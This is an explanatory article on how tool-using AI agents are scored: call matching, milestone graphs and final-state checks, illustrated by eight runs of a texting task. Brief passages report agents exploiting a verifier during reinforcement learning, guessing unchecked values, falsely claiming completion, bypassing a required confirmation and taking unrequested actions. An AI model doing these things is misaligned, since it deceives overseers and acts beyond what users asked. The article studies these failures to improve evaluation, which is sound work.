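# Trajectory Matching, Milestones and Final-State Checks as Success Criteria for Tool-Using Agents

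## Tool calls, environment state and a worked task

A tool-using agent is a program, built around a large language model, that operates other software to carry out a person's request, such as rebooking a flight or returning a parcel. The model writes an instruction naming a function and its arguments. The surrounding program executes the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then determines the next step.

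Testing or training a tool-using agent requires a rule for deciding whether it did what the user asked, and three kinds are common. Call matching compares the agent's calls, exactly or in part, with a reference solution, which is the sequence of calls that the task's author recorded as correct. A milestone graph lists events that must happen, with arrows showing which must come before others, and a run is scored by how well it fits the graph. Final-state checking tests only the state in which the agent left the software. The three often agree, but they differ when the order of steps doesn't matter, when the agent makes redundant calls, or when it leaves work half done. If a rule is used as the training signal, these differences can affect what the agent learns to do.

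### Calls and the state they act on

A tool call is a request by the agent to run a named function with given arguments. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with unreliable tools, represents a call as a pair made of a tool's name and a map from argument names to values, so sending a text might be written as `send_message(phone_number, content)`. A run is one attempt at a task, and its trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results. The agent sees only the user's messages, the descriptions of its tools and the results of earlier calls, so it never sees the full state of the environment it is acting on.

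An agent tested on a real phone or in a real shop could do damage, and nobody could restore the starting conditions for a second attempt. Researchers therefore build simulated services. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates the customer service of a shop and an airline. The shop has records of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the agent can reach only through its tools. Fixed Python code executes each call, so the same call on the same records always has the same effect.

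The contents of such databases and any settings that the tools read or change make up the environment state, which can be large. *ARE* (2025), a research platform from Meta, includes a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, chat and contacts. Each copy of the phone has a fictional owner, such as a retired French physics professor or a Chinese professional athlete, and holds on average at least 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of that person's data.

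A read-only call returns information and leaves the environment state unchanged, whereas a write call changes it. *PowerDAG* (2026), which describes an agent for analysing electricity grids, compares the state before and after each call and labels the tool a write tool if anything persistent has changed. This test also catches side effects that a tool's description omits. About half of the tools in τ-bench are write tools, with 7 of 15 in the retail domain and 6 of 13 in the airline domain. Because the label applies to the tool rather than to each call, a call to a write tool can fail and change nothing, as when `send_message` stops with a connection error.

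The distinction between read and write calls matters for scoring mainly because there are usually many sensible ways to look something up and far fewer to change it. Meta's researchers leave read-only calls out of their verification for this reason, and they design the scenarios in *ARE* so that only one set of write calls solves each of them. In a task that asks only for information, the message carrying the answer to the user counts as the write.

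Write calls also differ in whether the agent can safely repeat them. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as idempotent, meaning that it is safe to call again with the same arguments. Switching on a phone's cellular service is idempotent because a second call changes nothing, whereas repeating a call that sends a message gives the recipient a second copy. The marks are only hints, and a careless or dishonest provider can get them wrong. If a tool has no marks, the standard's defaults treat it as one that changes things, possibly destructively, and is unsafe to repeat.

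### From score to reward

Benchmarks use scores to compare agents, and reinforcement learning uses similar scores as rewards. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the run, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring rule can stay almost the same for both uses. Yao and colleagues give a run 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's replies contain the information the user needed, and 0 otherwise. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), a report on a language model for business software, describes a training sandbox in which the reward is 1 exactly when the agent's actions reproduce the reference end state.

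Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematical problems, is fast becoming the standard method for agents too, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The agent runs the same task several times. Each run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes runs with a positive advantage more probable and runs with a negative one less probable. If one run in a group of four passes, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing run has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed run has one of about −0.58. Every token in a run shares that run's advantage, including the tokens of useless calls in a successful run. If all four runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing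 to the update. With a pass/fail reward, the agent therefore learns only from tasks where some runs pass and others fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that there are fewer such tasks as training goes on, because the agent comes to pass every run of the easy tasks and still fails every run of the hard ones. *SEAL* (2026) proves that a pass/fail reward also gives all the failed runs in a group the same credit, whatever went wrong in them. Partial credit, a score between zero and one for a run that did part of the task, can break such ties, which may help or harm training.

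### The worked task

One small task shows most of the differences between the criteria. It adapts an example from *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an Apple benchmark whose tools depend on the settings of a simulated device. A user who is running ten minutes late asks the agent to text a contact, Dana, to say so. The phone's cellular service is off, which the user does not mention and may not know.

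At the start, the contacts database holds Dana's number and the message database holds no messages to her. Wi-Fi is on. Low battery mode, which in ToolSandbox prevents cellular service from being switched on, is off. The `send_message` tool takes a phone number, not a name, and if cellular service is off, it raises a connection error and records no message. The contact lookup works with or without cellular service.

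The reference solution has three calls: `search_contacts` for Dana's number, `set_cellular_service(on)`, and `send_message` with the number and the text. Sending depends on both earlier calls, which are independent of each other. Here are eight runs that an agent might produce.

| Run | Tool calls, in order | What the run leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| A | `search_contacts`, `set_cellular_service(on)`, `send_message` | Service on, one message to Dana |
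| B | `set_cellular_service(on)`, `search_contacts`, `send_message` | Service on, one message |
| C | `search_contacts`, `search_contacts`, `set_cellular_service(on)`, `send_message` | Service on, one message |
| D | `search_contacts`, `send_message` (fails), `set_cellular_service(on)`, `send_message` | Service on, one message |
| E | `search_contacts`, `set_cellular_service(on)` | Service on, no message |
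| F | `search_contacts`, `set_cellular_service(on)`, `send_message`, `send_message` | Service on, two identical messages |
| G | `set_cellular_service(on)`, `send_message` to a guessed number that happens to be Dana's | Service on, one message |
| H | `search_contacts`, `set_wifi_status(off)`, `set_wifi_status(on)`, `set_cellular_service(on)`, `send_message` | Service on, Wi-Fi on as before, one message |

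Six of the eight runs (all but E and F) end in the same environment state, apart from the identifier that the sandbox gives each sent message.

A sensible user would accept A, B, C and D. The order of the first two calls in B doesn't matter, and Lu and colleagues explicitly allow the lookup to come before or after the change of setting. The second lookup in C wastes a moment, but Dana has her text and nothing else has changed. The extra call might matter to whoever pays for the agent's computing, and *Salesforce Koa* does include a gate on duplicate calls in the reward for its simulated dialogues.

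Run D is arguably more natural than A, although it looks clumsier. An agent cannot tell from the request that the service is off, so one that makes exactly the calls in A has switched it on as a precaution, whereas whoever wrote the reference solution already knew the phone's state. An agent without that knowledge can try to send, read the error and fix the cause. Lu and colleagues use this same sequence to illustrate their benchmark. The second send is safe because the first had no effect.

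The same repetition is a fault in run F because the first send succeeded, so Dana gets the text twice. The duplicate is a minor problem here but would be more serious if the tool made payments. Run E fails outright because Dana gets no text, although the agent found the number, removed the obstacle and needed only one more call to finish the job. The value of that progress to the user depends partly on the agent's final report, which the table leaves out. The user can take over if the agent says it has not sent the text yet, but not if it falsely says the task is done.

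Run G is harder to judge. The user got what they asked for, with one call fewer than in the reference. But the agent had no grounds for the number, and the prompt that ToolSandbox gives its agents includes the line "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions." Demanding a lookup for every value would be too strict. Lu and colleagues let agents work out some values without using the utility tool provided, and they observe that larger models tend to recall the coordinates of famous places. A model can know where the Golden Gate Bridge is, but it cannot know the number of a private person it has never looked up. A pass seems right if the score is meant to record the service this user received, but it is badly misleading if the score is meant to predict what the agent will do for the next user, because the next guess will probably reach a stranger.

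Customer service tasks have a similar gap. Yao and colleagues concede that a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success. In their example, an agent issues the correct return without first getting the user's confirmation. This violates the shop's policy but leaves the database in the same state as if the user had confirmed.

In run H the agent does look up the number, but it also switches Wi-Fi off and on again, which nobody requested and the task did not need. People do the same when a connection misbehaves, and every setting ends where it should, but doing this on a real phone might have dropped a call or a download. The simulated phone has no download to lose, so its final state could not show the harm. Meta's *ARE* is stricter and checks each write call in turn. One reason it gives is safety, since these checks can distinguish an agent that puts a calendar event in the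 wrong place and then corrects itself from one that gets it right the first time. That distinction might matter little to a user who cares only about the calendar at the end of the day, but it matters more when the intermediate step is a deletion or an email that no later call can recall.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Readers can score runs A to H from the criteria's definitions, without running an agent. But they can't tell from the definitions how often agents produce runs like G or H. If such runs are rare, two criteria that disagree about them may still rank the same agents in the same order. Studies that score one set of recorded runs by several criteria measure how often the criteria disagree in practice.

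Those studies describe agents as they were when the researchers recorded the runs, and training changes the mix of behaviours. Suppose an agent's reward treats G exactly like A. The reward then pushes the agent towards looking numbers up only where its guesses are wrong. Whether the agent drifts towards guessing will depend on how often its guesses are right and how strong its habit of looking things up was to begin with. Definitions and old runs can't settle this question. It requires training experiments, which show what behaviour follows when a criterion supplies the reward. These experiments can also expose weaknesses that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee. For example, Meta's researchers added a check on the general sanity of the agent's messages to *ARE* after they saw agents exploiting the verifier during reinforcement learning.

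## Matching the agent's calls against a reference sequence

Anyone who uses call matching has to decide when two calls count as equal and how closely the agent's list of calls must agree with the reference solution, and either decision can change whether the agent passes.

### Origins in single-call benchmarks

The method grew out of tests that asked a model for one call at a time. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from three public hubs, and used GPT-4 to write ten user requests for each. The model under test read a request, such as one for software that transcribes recorded speech, and wrote the line of code that loads a suitable model. The researchers compared this code with the reference call because they argued that running it and testing the result would work badly here. Over 40 models can classify an image, and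 the DenseNet family alone comes in four configurations, so a test can't easily show whether the chosen call is equivalent to the reference. Multiple correct answers are a problem for comparing code too, because matching against a reference that names one image classifier counts all the other suitable ones as wrong.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *API-Bank*, compared the effects of an agent's calls with those of reference calls. They built 73 working tools, and annotators recorded the correct calls for 314 dialogues, 753 calls in all. The system resets its databases before each evaluation. A call is correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same results, and the score is the share of correct calls. An argument can therefore differ from the annotated one if it has the same effect. This method requires a working copy of every tool, which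 took the engineers 98 person-days, and they had to store search results so that a repeated query would always give the same answer. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) instead describes API-Bank as requiring an exact match of tool names and parameters, so two accuracy figures for the benchmark may not measure the same thing.

The group behind Gorilla later built the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which made comparing parsed code a common test for new models. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method scales easily to thousands of functions and covers both serial and parallel calls in several programming languages. According to *ChatGLM* (2024), the leaderboard had about 2,000 questions in 2024 and three kinds of test. One compared parsed calls, another executed them, and the last checked whether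 the model recognised that none of the available functions suited the request. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports that execution scores for calls to web services were brittle because the services were sometimes unavailable or limited the number of calls. The leaderboard has since added multi-turn conversations, for which it also compares the state of a simulator.

### When two calls count as the same

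The leaderboard's checker parses each call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the structured form in which a compiler represents code, with the function's name at the top and its arguments as branches. The tree leaves out spacing and punctuation, so an agent doesn't fail for an extra space, as it would if the checker compared plain text. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the parsed form also lets the checker accept arguments in a different order while still checking their types strictly.

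The checker first compares the function names. In the version of the rules that *UniACE* (2026) gives to a language-model judge, the names must match exactly, including capitalization. The checker then tests whether the agent supplied the required parameters with the right data types, as *APIGen* (2024) explains. Each value must also appear in the task's list of accepted values. If a value is itself a list, its items must be in the recorded order, according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), and if a task needs several calls, one wrong call fails all of them.

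These steps work well for the call that switches on cellular service on the user's phone, which has one argument with two possible values. They work much less well for `send_message`. If the contacts database stores the number as 555-0142 and the agent writes +1 555 0142, the call fails the check unless the task's author allowed for that format. The message text is even harder to match, since no list could include every polite way to say that someone is running ten minutes late. Matching the lookup call is a similar problem, because a search for "dana" probably finds the same contact as a search for "Dana".

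An agent's score can change greatly depending on how much of each call the checker compares. In *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025), the model Command R scored 0.877 for choosing functions on tasks of medium difficulty but only 0.134 on the AST match of parameters. Some of that gap may come from values that would have worked but that the checker did not recognise, though we can't tell how much from the score alone.

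Evaluators can loosen the comparison in several ways, each of which lets some errors through. Patil and colleagues ignored optional arguments in *Gorilla*. A call that loads the DenseNet-121 network therefore counts as correct with or without `pretrained=True`, although in PyTorch that argument determines whether the network has trained weights, without which it can't classify images usefully. *Agent WARPP* (2025) measures parameters separately from its precision and recall for tools, so those two scores are the same whether a text goes to the right person or the wrong one.

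Another option is to have a language model compare the difficult arguments. *HammerBench* (2024) instructs its model to accept "office" and "Offices" as the same place of departure, and to reject a call whose number of parameters differs from the label's. This handles the wording of a message far better than a list does, but a language model costs money to run and may judge the same pair differently on another run. A sensible compromise is to require strict equality for identifiers and settings and use the model only for free text.

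### Five rules for comparing the lists

Once an evaluator can tell whether two calls are equal, it needs a second rule to judge the whole run. Most of the options in use come from two toolkits. One is `agentevals`, a package from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. The other is Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), whose *Evaluation Criteria* lists its matching modes. In the table, a call's partner is an equal call on the other list, and each call can have at most one partner.

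| Rule | A run passes if | LangChain | ADK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact order | The lists have the same length and agree at every position | `strict` | `EXACT` |
| Same calls in any order | Every call on both lists has a partner | `unordered` | – |
| In order, extras allowed | Deleting some of the agent's calls, or none, leaves exactly the reference | – | `IN_ORDER` |
| Superset | Every reference call has a partner | `superset` | `ANY_ORDER` |
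| Subset | Every one of the agent's calls has a partner | `subset` | – |

LangChain and ADK have modes with similar names but different criteria. LangChain's `unordered` mode fails a run that contains an extra call, whereas ADK's `ANY_ORDER` mode allows extra calls and so corresponds to LangChain's `superset`. An evaluator who moves a test between the toolkits and chooses the mode by its name will change the criterion without noticing.

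ADK applies exact order by default. It scores each of the user's turns 1 or 0 and averages the scores, so a conversation of four turns with one deviation gets 0.75. A guide to ADK on skills.sh warns that models often make calls nobody asked for, such as a web search after saving the user's preferences, and that these fail the default rule. It recommends using one of the two modes that tolerate extra calls. MLflow provides the same three modes. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* supplies exact, in-order and any-order scorers as tools for a language-model judge, which decides the final score.

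The software also has to pair the agent's calls with reference calls, and this can go wrong when a reference call accepts more than one value. Suppose a user wants one reminder at nine or ten o'clock and another at ten. The agent sets the ten o'clock reminder first and then the one for nine. A greedy program pairs each call with the first free reference call that accepts it, so it pairs the ten o'clock reminder with "nine or ten". The nine o'clock reminder then fails, because the remaining reference call accepts only ten. Maximum bipartite matching, the standard algorithm for finding the largest possible set of pairs, matches both reminders. In *AuditKIT*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) reviewed the scoring code of existing tools and found greedy pairing in BFCL, `agentevals` and DeepEval, another evaluation library. Their own library uses maximum bipartite matching.

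### The eight runs under each rule

The next table applies the rules to the runs from the worked task, assuming that any reasonable wording of the text to Dana counts as a match. Under literal equality, even run A would fail unless the agent's message matched the task author's exactly.

| Run | Exact order | Same calls, any order | In order, extras allowed | Superset | Subset | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
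| A: as in the reference | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| B: setting before lookup | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| C: repeated lookup | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 0.86 |
| D: failed send, then recovery | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 0.86 |
| E: never sends | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | 0.80 |
| F: sends twice | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 0.86 |
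| G: guessed number | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | 0.80 |
| H: Wi-Fi off and on | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 0.75 |

A sensible user would accept runs A, B, C and D, and none of the rules passes exactly those four. Superset is the only rule that passes them all, but it also passes run F, in which Dana gets the text twice. Subset passes run E, in which she gets nothing, and it would pass an agent that made no calls. LangChain recommends subset as a test of efficiency, and it makes little sense as the only criterion of success.

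The last column gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that have a partner in the reference, and recall is the share of reference calls that have a partner in the run. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that handle images as well as text, uses recall to catch omitted tools and precision to catch unnecessary calls that waste resources. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the agent made *m* calls, the reference has *n* and *k* pairs match, then

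F1 = 2*k* / (*m* + *n*).

For run C this gives 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or about 0.86. Run F gets the same score, so F1 doesn't distinguish a harmless repeated lookup from a duplicate message. Runs D and F both consist of one lookup, one change of setting and two identical sends, and differ only in when the first send happens. That send fails in D because the service is off, but succeeds in F. A rule that ignores order can't separate the two runs. Neither can the in-order rule, because deleting the first send from either run leaves the reference. None of these rules checks the tool's reply, which shows whether the first send succeeded.

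F1 also gives run E a higher score than run H. Run E never sends the text, but both its calls are in the reference, whereas run H sends the text after two unnecessary calls. An evaluator who reports an agent's average F1 therefore treats a missing message as a smaller fault than a brief Wi-Fi interruption, and few users would agree. The weights matter more when the score is used as a reward, as in ToolRL and other methods that train agents on how well their calls match.

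Small changes in the definition can change the scores considerably. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines precision by counting how many of the agent's calls "also appear in the reference trajectory". As worded, the rule doesn't require each call to match a different reference call, so the second text in run F counts as correct and the run gets full marks. Pydantic, which makes evaluation software for Python programs, takes account of order by counting only the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of calls that can be produced from both the run and the reference by deleting calls. For run B that list has two calls, which gives an F1 of 0.67. That score would rank run B last of the eight, even though it did everything the user wanted without a wasted step.

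### Why evaluators still match calls

Call matching is still used despite its many odd verdicts, partly because it needs no working environment. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* documents software that saves the model's responses and then scores the saved files with a separate command. Nobody has to build a simulated phone or restore its database between runs. The scoring is also cheap and repeatable. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compares formats for describing tools to a model, ranks BFCL as the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because the AST check avoids the cost and variance of a language-model judge.

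Call matching can also score a single turn. An evaluator gives the model the recorded start of a conversation, asks for the next call and compares it with the reference for that step. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) draws on three benchmarks that have a correct call for every step. One has 2,334 correct calls from financial queries and the same number of wrong ones, each made by changing a single argument. Final-state checking could not use such data directly because there is no finished run.

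Run D shows a drawback of scoring turn by turn. Given a record in which the agent has just looked up Dana's number, many agents would try to send the text. The reference call at that step changes the setting, so the attempt counts as an error. The agent never gets the connection error that would have revealed the service was off, so the evaluator can't tell whether it would have recovered.

A mismatch shows where a run went wrong, which helps whoever has to fix the agent. A failed final-state check on run E shows that there is no message to Dana, while a list of unmatched calls shows that the agent found the number, switched the service on and stopped. In *Gorilla*, Patil and colleagues used matching on single calls to separate two kinds of failure. On TorchHub calls, without access to documentation, the GPT-4 of 2023 chose the right call 39% of the time, chose a wrong but existing one 25%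 of the time, and invented a call that was in no database about 37% of the time. The two failures need different remedies, and a pass rate alone would not distinguish them.

Read-only tasks are perhaps the best argument for matching. If the user only asks for Dana's number, every run leaves the phone unchanged, even one in which the agent invents a number without looking it up. A final-state check therefore can't distinguish a guess from a real lookup, but requiring a `search_contacts` call can. Most of the matching rules catch the guess in run G for the same reason. Matching can't confirm that the agent then reported the number correctly, so a read-only task also needs a check on the reply.

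In some tasks, the path is part of what the user or the agent's operator wants. LangChain's example is an agent that must look up the policy before it authorises an action. If it looks up the policy afterwards, the records may look the same, but the lookup can't prevent a wrongful authorisation, so exact order is a reasonable criterion. Matching is also a good first test. Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of evaluations, includes a simplified version of the leaderboard. Its *BFCL* presents this version as a way to check models for problems with tool calls before testing them on more complex tasks.

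### Objections and repairs

A common complaint is that a reference records only one route when several would work. Dana's number might be in an earlier message as well as in the contacts database, and an agent that reads the message doesn't need the lookup. The usual solution is to record several references for a task and pass a run that matches any of them. Arora and colleagues' library supports references with several routes. This works for short tasks, but if a task has five parts and each can be done in two ways, a complete set has 32 references, and someone has to think of both ways for each part. Authors who know that the service is off may also overlook a route like the one in run D.

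Allowing extra calls handles harmless repetition, but it also accepts the duplicate text in run F. A better fix is to compare only the calls that changed something. Meta's *ARE* does this by leaving read-only calls out of verification. If an evaluator keeps only the successful write calls and requires them in exact order, the reference shrinks to the change of setting and the send. Runs A, B, C and D all pass because the lookups and the failed send drop out, while E fails because it lacks a call and F and H fail because they have extra calls. These results are closer to the sensible user's verdict than any column in the table above. However, the record must now include the tools' replies to distinguish failed sends from successful ones, so somebody has to run the tools. The guess in run G also passes, because the missing lookup was a read-only call.

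References can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) had three experts review the full records of 200 tasks from BFCL v4, and they disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of them. This result probably doesn't discredit call matching. The researchers broke down the failures for 50 tasks, all multi-turn conversations, and of the 25 official failures among these, 20 came from a mismatch in the simulator's state and five from an empty response. The audit gives no separate error rate for the AST check. Finding such errors by hand took 89 hours of expert time for 496 tasks from four benchmarks.

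The objection about order can be stated most precisely. A task with *n* independent steps can be completed in *n*! orders. Someone who asks an agent to set four alarms would be equally happy with any of the 24 possible sequences of calls, but an exact match to one reference rejects 23 of them. With six alarms, it rejects 719 of 720. Real agents won't fail nearly that often, because both they and the people who write references probably tend to follow the order of the user's request. Still, whether an agent passes depends partly on whether it orders the calls the same way as the reference writer.

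The strict rule seems even stranger when calls are parallel. An agent can request the lookup and the setting change in one message, and then their order doesn't matter to the user. Arora and colleagues found that the tools they reviewed flatten the calls from different turns into one list, so the evaluator may be comparing the order in which the agent happened to write them.

Ignoring order altogether is too lenient. The three calls in the reference for Dana's text have six possible orders, and the any-order rule accepts all six. In three of them the agent tries to send before it switches the service on, so the send fails and Dana gets nothing. An agent that looks up the number, tries to send, sees the error, switches the service on and then stops has made exactly the calls in the reference, so it passes the any-order rule with an F1 of 1.0. Only two of the six orders put the send after both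 of the calls it depends on, and an author could record each of them as a separate reference. But four independent alarms would then need 24 references, most of them redundant. Recording the dependencies themselves takes far less work. Dana's task has two, since the send needs both the number and the service, and together they allow only the two good orders.

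## Scoring progress with a graph of required milestones

ToolSandbox, the Apple benchmark behind the worked task, records dependencies like these as arrows in a milestone graph. Some of the milestones that Lu and colleagues define describe the contents of a database, so the agent can bring them about however it likes. Others name a call that it must make. For a text sent from a phone whose cellular service is off, the paper gives four:

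1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The messages database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

There is no arrow between milestones 1 and 2, so runs A and B both fit the graph.

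### From snapshots to a score

ToolSandbox keeps a snapshot of all its databases at every turn, where a turn is any message from the user, the agent or a tool. It also logs each call with its inputs and output, so the scoring program can check calls and stored data in the same way. The program compares every milestone with every snapshot, which gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the best way to assign the milestones to snapshots without breaking the order in the graph. The score is the average similarity under the best assignment:

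*S*⁺ = max over *f* of (1/*m*) Σ sim(*v*ᵢ, *f*(*v*ᵢ))

Here *m* is the number of milestones, *f*(*v*ᵢ) is the snapshot assigned to milestone *v*ᵢ, and the maximum covers only the assignments that respect the arrows. If a run has 12 messages and four milestones, there are 495 ways to choose four snapshots. The graph for Dana's text allows two orders, which makes 990 assignments to compare. A milestone that never happened still gets a snapshot, but with a similarity of 0, so it lowers the average without reducing the score to zero.

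This search detects the failure in the run that the any-order rule wrongly passed, in which the agent switches the service on after its send has failed and then stops. If the program matches milestone 3 to the failed send, it must match milestone 1 to an earlier snapshot, where the service is still off. If it matches milestone 1 to the snapshot where the service comes on, there is no later send for milestone 3. Milestone 4 also gets no credit because the messages database is empty, so the run scores 0.5 either way.

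How the program measures similarity depends on the data. A setting or a phone number either matches or doesn't. The program compares calls as parsed code, much as the Berkeley leaderboard does. Message texts get a ROUGE-L score, which is an F1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the milestone's text is "I'm running ten minutes late" and the agent writes "Running about ten minutes late, sorry", the shared sequence has four words and the texts have five and six. The score is therefore 2 × 4 / (5 + 6), or about 0.73.

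The program combines the scores for a database row's columns by taking their geometric mean. If the phone number is right and scores 1, and the text scores 0.73, the row scores √(1 × 0.73), or about 0.85. If the milestone describes several rows, the program finds the best pairing of rows and takes the geometric mean again. A geometric mean is useful here because a single zero makes the result zero. The same text sent to a wrong number therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.36.

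ROUGE-L is still a crude measure of meaning. "Sorry, be there at 8:10" might be the most useful text for Dana, but it shares no words with the recorded text, so milestone 4 would score 0.

### The eight runs

The next table scores the runs from the worked task, again assuming that any reasonable wording counts as a full match. The last column applies a cut-off of 0.55, which some researchers have used to turn the score into a pass or fail.

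| Run | 1: service on | 2: lookup | 3: send call | 4: message stored | Score | Above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: as in the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| B: setting before lookup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| C: repeated lookup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| D: failed send, then recovery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| E: never sends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| F: sends twice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
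| G: guessed number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | yes |
| H: Wi-Fi off and on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |

Runs A, B, C and D all get full marks. No call-matching rule gave all four full marks without making an odd mistake elsewhere. Run E gets half marks for its two useful steps. Run H, which sent the text, scores well above run E, whereas F1 ranked E higher.

The paper explains how to compare a milestone with a table that has the same number of rows, but it doesn't cover a table with one message too many, as in run F. This omission probably doesn't matter here, because the agent sends the two texts one after the other, and the database holds exactly one message to Dana in the snapshot after the first send. The search can assign milestone 4 to that snapshot and ignore what comes later. Similarly, if an agent sets a reminder correctly and then deletes it, the milestone still counts as met unless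 something else in the graph forbids the deletion.

The scores for E and G also depend on how many milestones the author wrote for each part of the job. The list above has two for sending, one for the call and one for its effect. Lu and colleagues note that they mostly track state changes through the database rather than the call, and `send_message` doesn't appear in their count of milestones by tool. Without milestone 3, runs E and G both get 0.67, so an agent that found the right number but sent nothing scores the same as one that guessed the number and got the text to Dana.

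### Guardrails, data flow and minefields

An author can tighten the graph with conditions that involve two milestones. One kind, the guardrail, checks that a particular database doesn't change between them. To catch the second text in run F, the author could add the agent's closing report to the user as a fifth milestone that counts only if the messages database hasn't changed since milestone 4. Run F's score would then drop to 0.8. This works only if a table with two messages fails to match milestone 4. Otherwise the search can match milestone 4 to a snapshot taken after the second text, and the condition would be met.

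Another kind of condition requires a later call to use the output of an earlier one. For Dana's text, the number in `send_message` would have to be the one `search_contacts` returned. Run G has no lookup, so it would presumably lose the credit for milestone 3 as well and fall to 0.5. Few checks in use separate a guess from a lookup this directly. An ordinary comparison of arguments can't detect the guess in run G, because the guessed number was correct.

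Events that must not happen, called minefields, go into a separate graph. The program computes their similarity *S*⁻ in the same way as for the milestones, and the final score is *S*⁺ if *S*⁻ = 0, and 0 otherwise. A minefield that matches any snapshot with Wi-Fi off would lower run H's score from 1.0 to 0. That seems harsh for a brief interruption, but it would be appropriate for a deletion or a payment.

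The rule requires similarity to a minefield to be exactly zero, so even a slight resemblance reduces the score to zero. For example, if a minefield for an insulting message is scored by ROUGE-L, a harmless message that shares even one word with the insult could trigger it. Minefields therefore need strict comparisons, even where loose ones are fine for milestones.

Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks they have made impossible by withholding a tool. In one of these tasks, the agent can't get the current time, so any call to `timestamp_diff`, which calculates the interval between two times, must contain an invented value. GPT-4 made such a call and scored 0.

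### What the benchmark found

ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools. Every category count in the paper is a multiple of eight, and the researchers tested eight arrangements of the tools, for example with distracting tools added or argument descriptions removed. The benchmark therefore seems to sample only 129 distinct tasks, each in eight versions.

In 2024, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 73.0 out of 100, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 69.2. Some weaker models did surprisingly well on the 224 impossible scenarios. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 on these, compared with 42.0 for GPT-4o, but only 9.5 on tasks that needed several calls. It often wrote code when it should have called a tool, and an agent that calls no tools can't hit a minefield. Lu and colleagues treat its high score as a side effect of this failure.

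The impossible scenarios make up 22% of the benchmark, but they accounted for more than half of Mistral-7B's overall score of 29.8, compared with about an eighth of GPT-4o's. Anyone who uses minefields should report these tasks separately, as Lu and colleagues did, and preferably leave them out of the average.

A minefield also catches only the bad calls that its author anticipated. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, tested whether agents do better when a memory of past runs suggests the next tool. They read 30 scenarios in which one model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, had improved with the memory, and identified the 86 turns that made the difference. In 20% of those turns, the agent had followed a wrong suggestion. All of these cases came from impossible tasks, where the agent should have declined to act, but no minefield covered the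 irrelevant tool it called, so the runs counted as successes.

Redundant calls don't affect the score, and Lu and colleagues report the number of turns separately. If the agent makes one call per message, run A takes 8 turns from the user's request to the agent's reply, C and D take 10, and H takes 12. Run G takes only 6 because it guesses instead of looking things up. The researchers warn against reading turn counts alone because a model may be confidently wrong and stop early. Turn counts are safer to compare between models with similar scores. Claude 3 Opus, which scored slightly lower than GPT-4o, averaged 11.6 turns to GPT-4o's 12.2.

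An experiment by Hwang and colleagues suggests that a score that ignores extra calls can encourage more of them. They told agents without any memory not to answer or give up until they had tried the available tools. The average score of gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.579 to 0.645, and that of gemma-4-E4B-it from 0.588 to 0.621. In the scenarios that turned from failures into successes, the agents made 2.7 and 2.0 times as many tool calls as before. Some of the additional calls surely did work that the agents had previously left undone, so most users would welcome the change. But the score doesn't count useless calls, so it would have risen just as much if half of the additional calls had been useless.

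### Turning the score into a pass

Many comparisons need a success rate rather than an average of partial scores. Hwang and colleagues count a scenario as a success if its score exceeds 0.55. They attribute this rule to *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic-Procedural Memory* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports ToolSandbox results as 1 for a completed task and 0 for an incomplete one.

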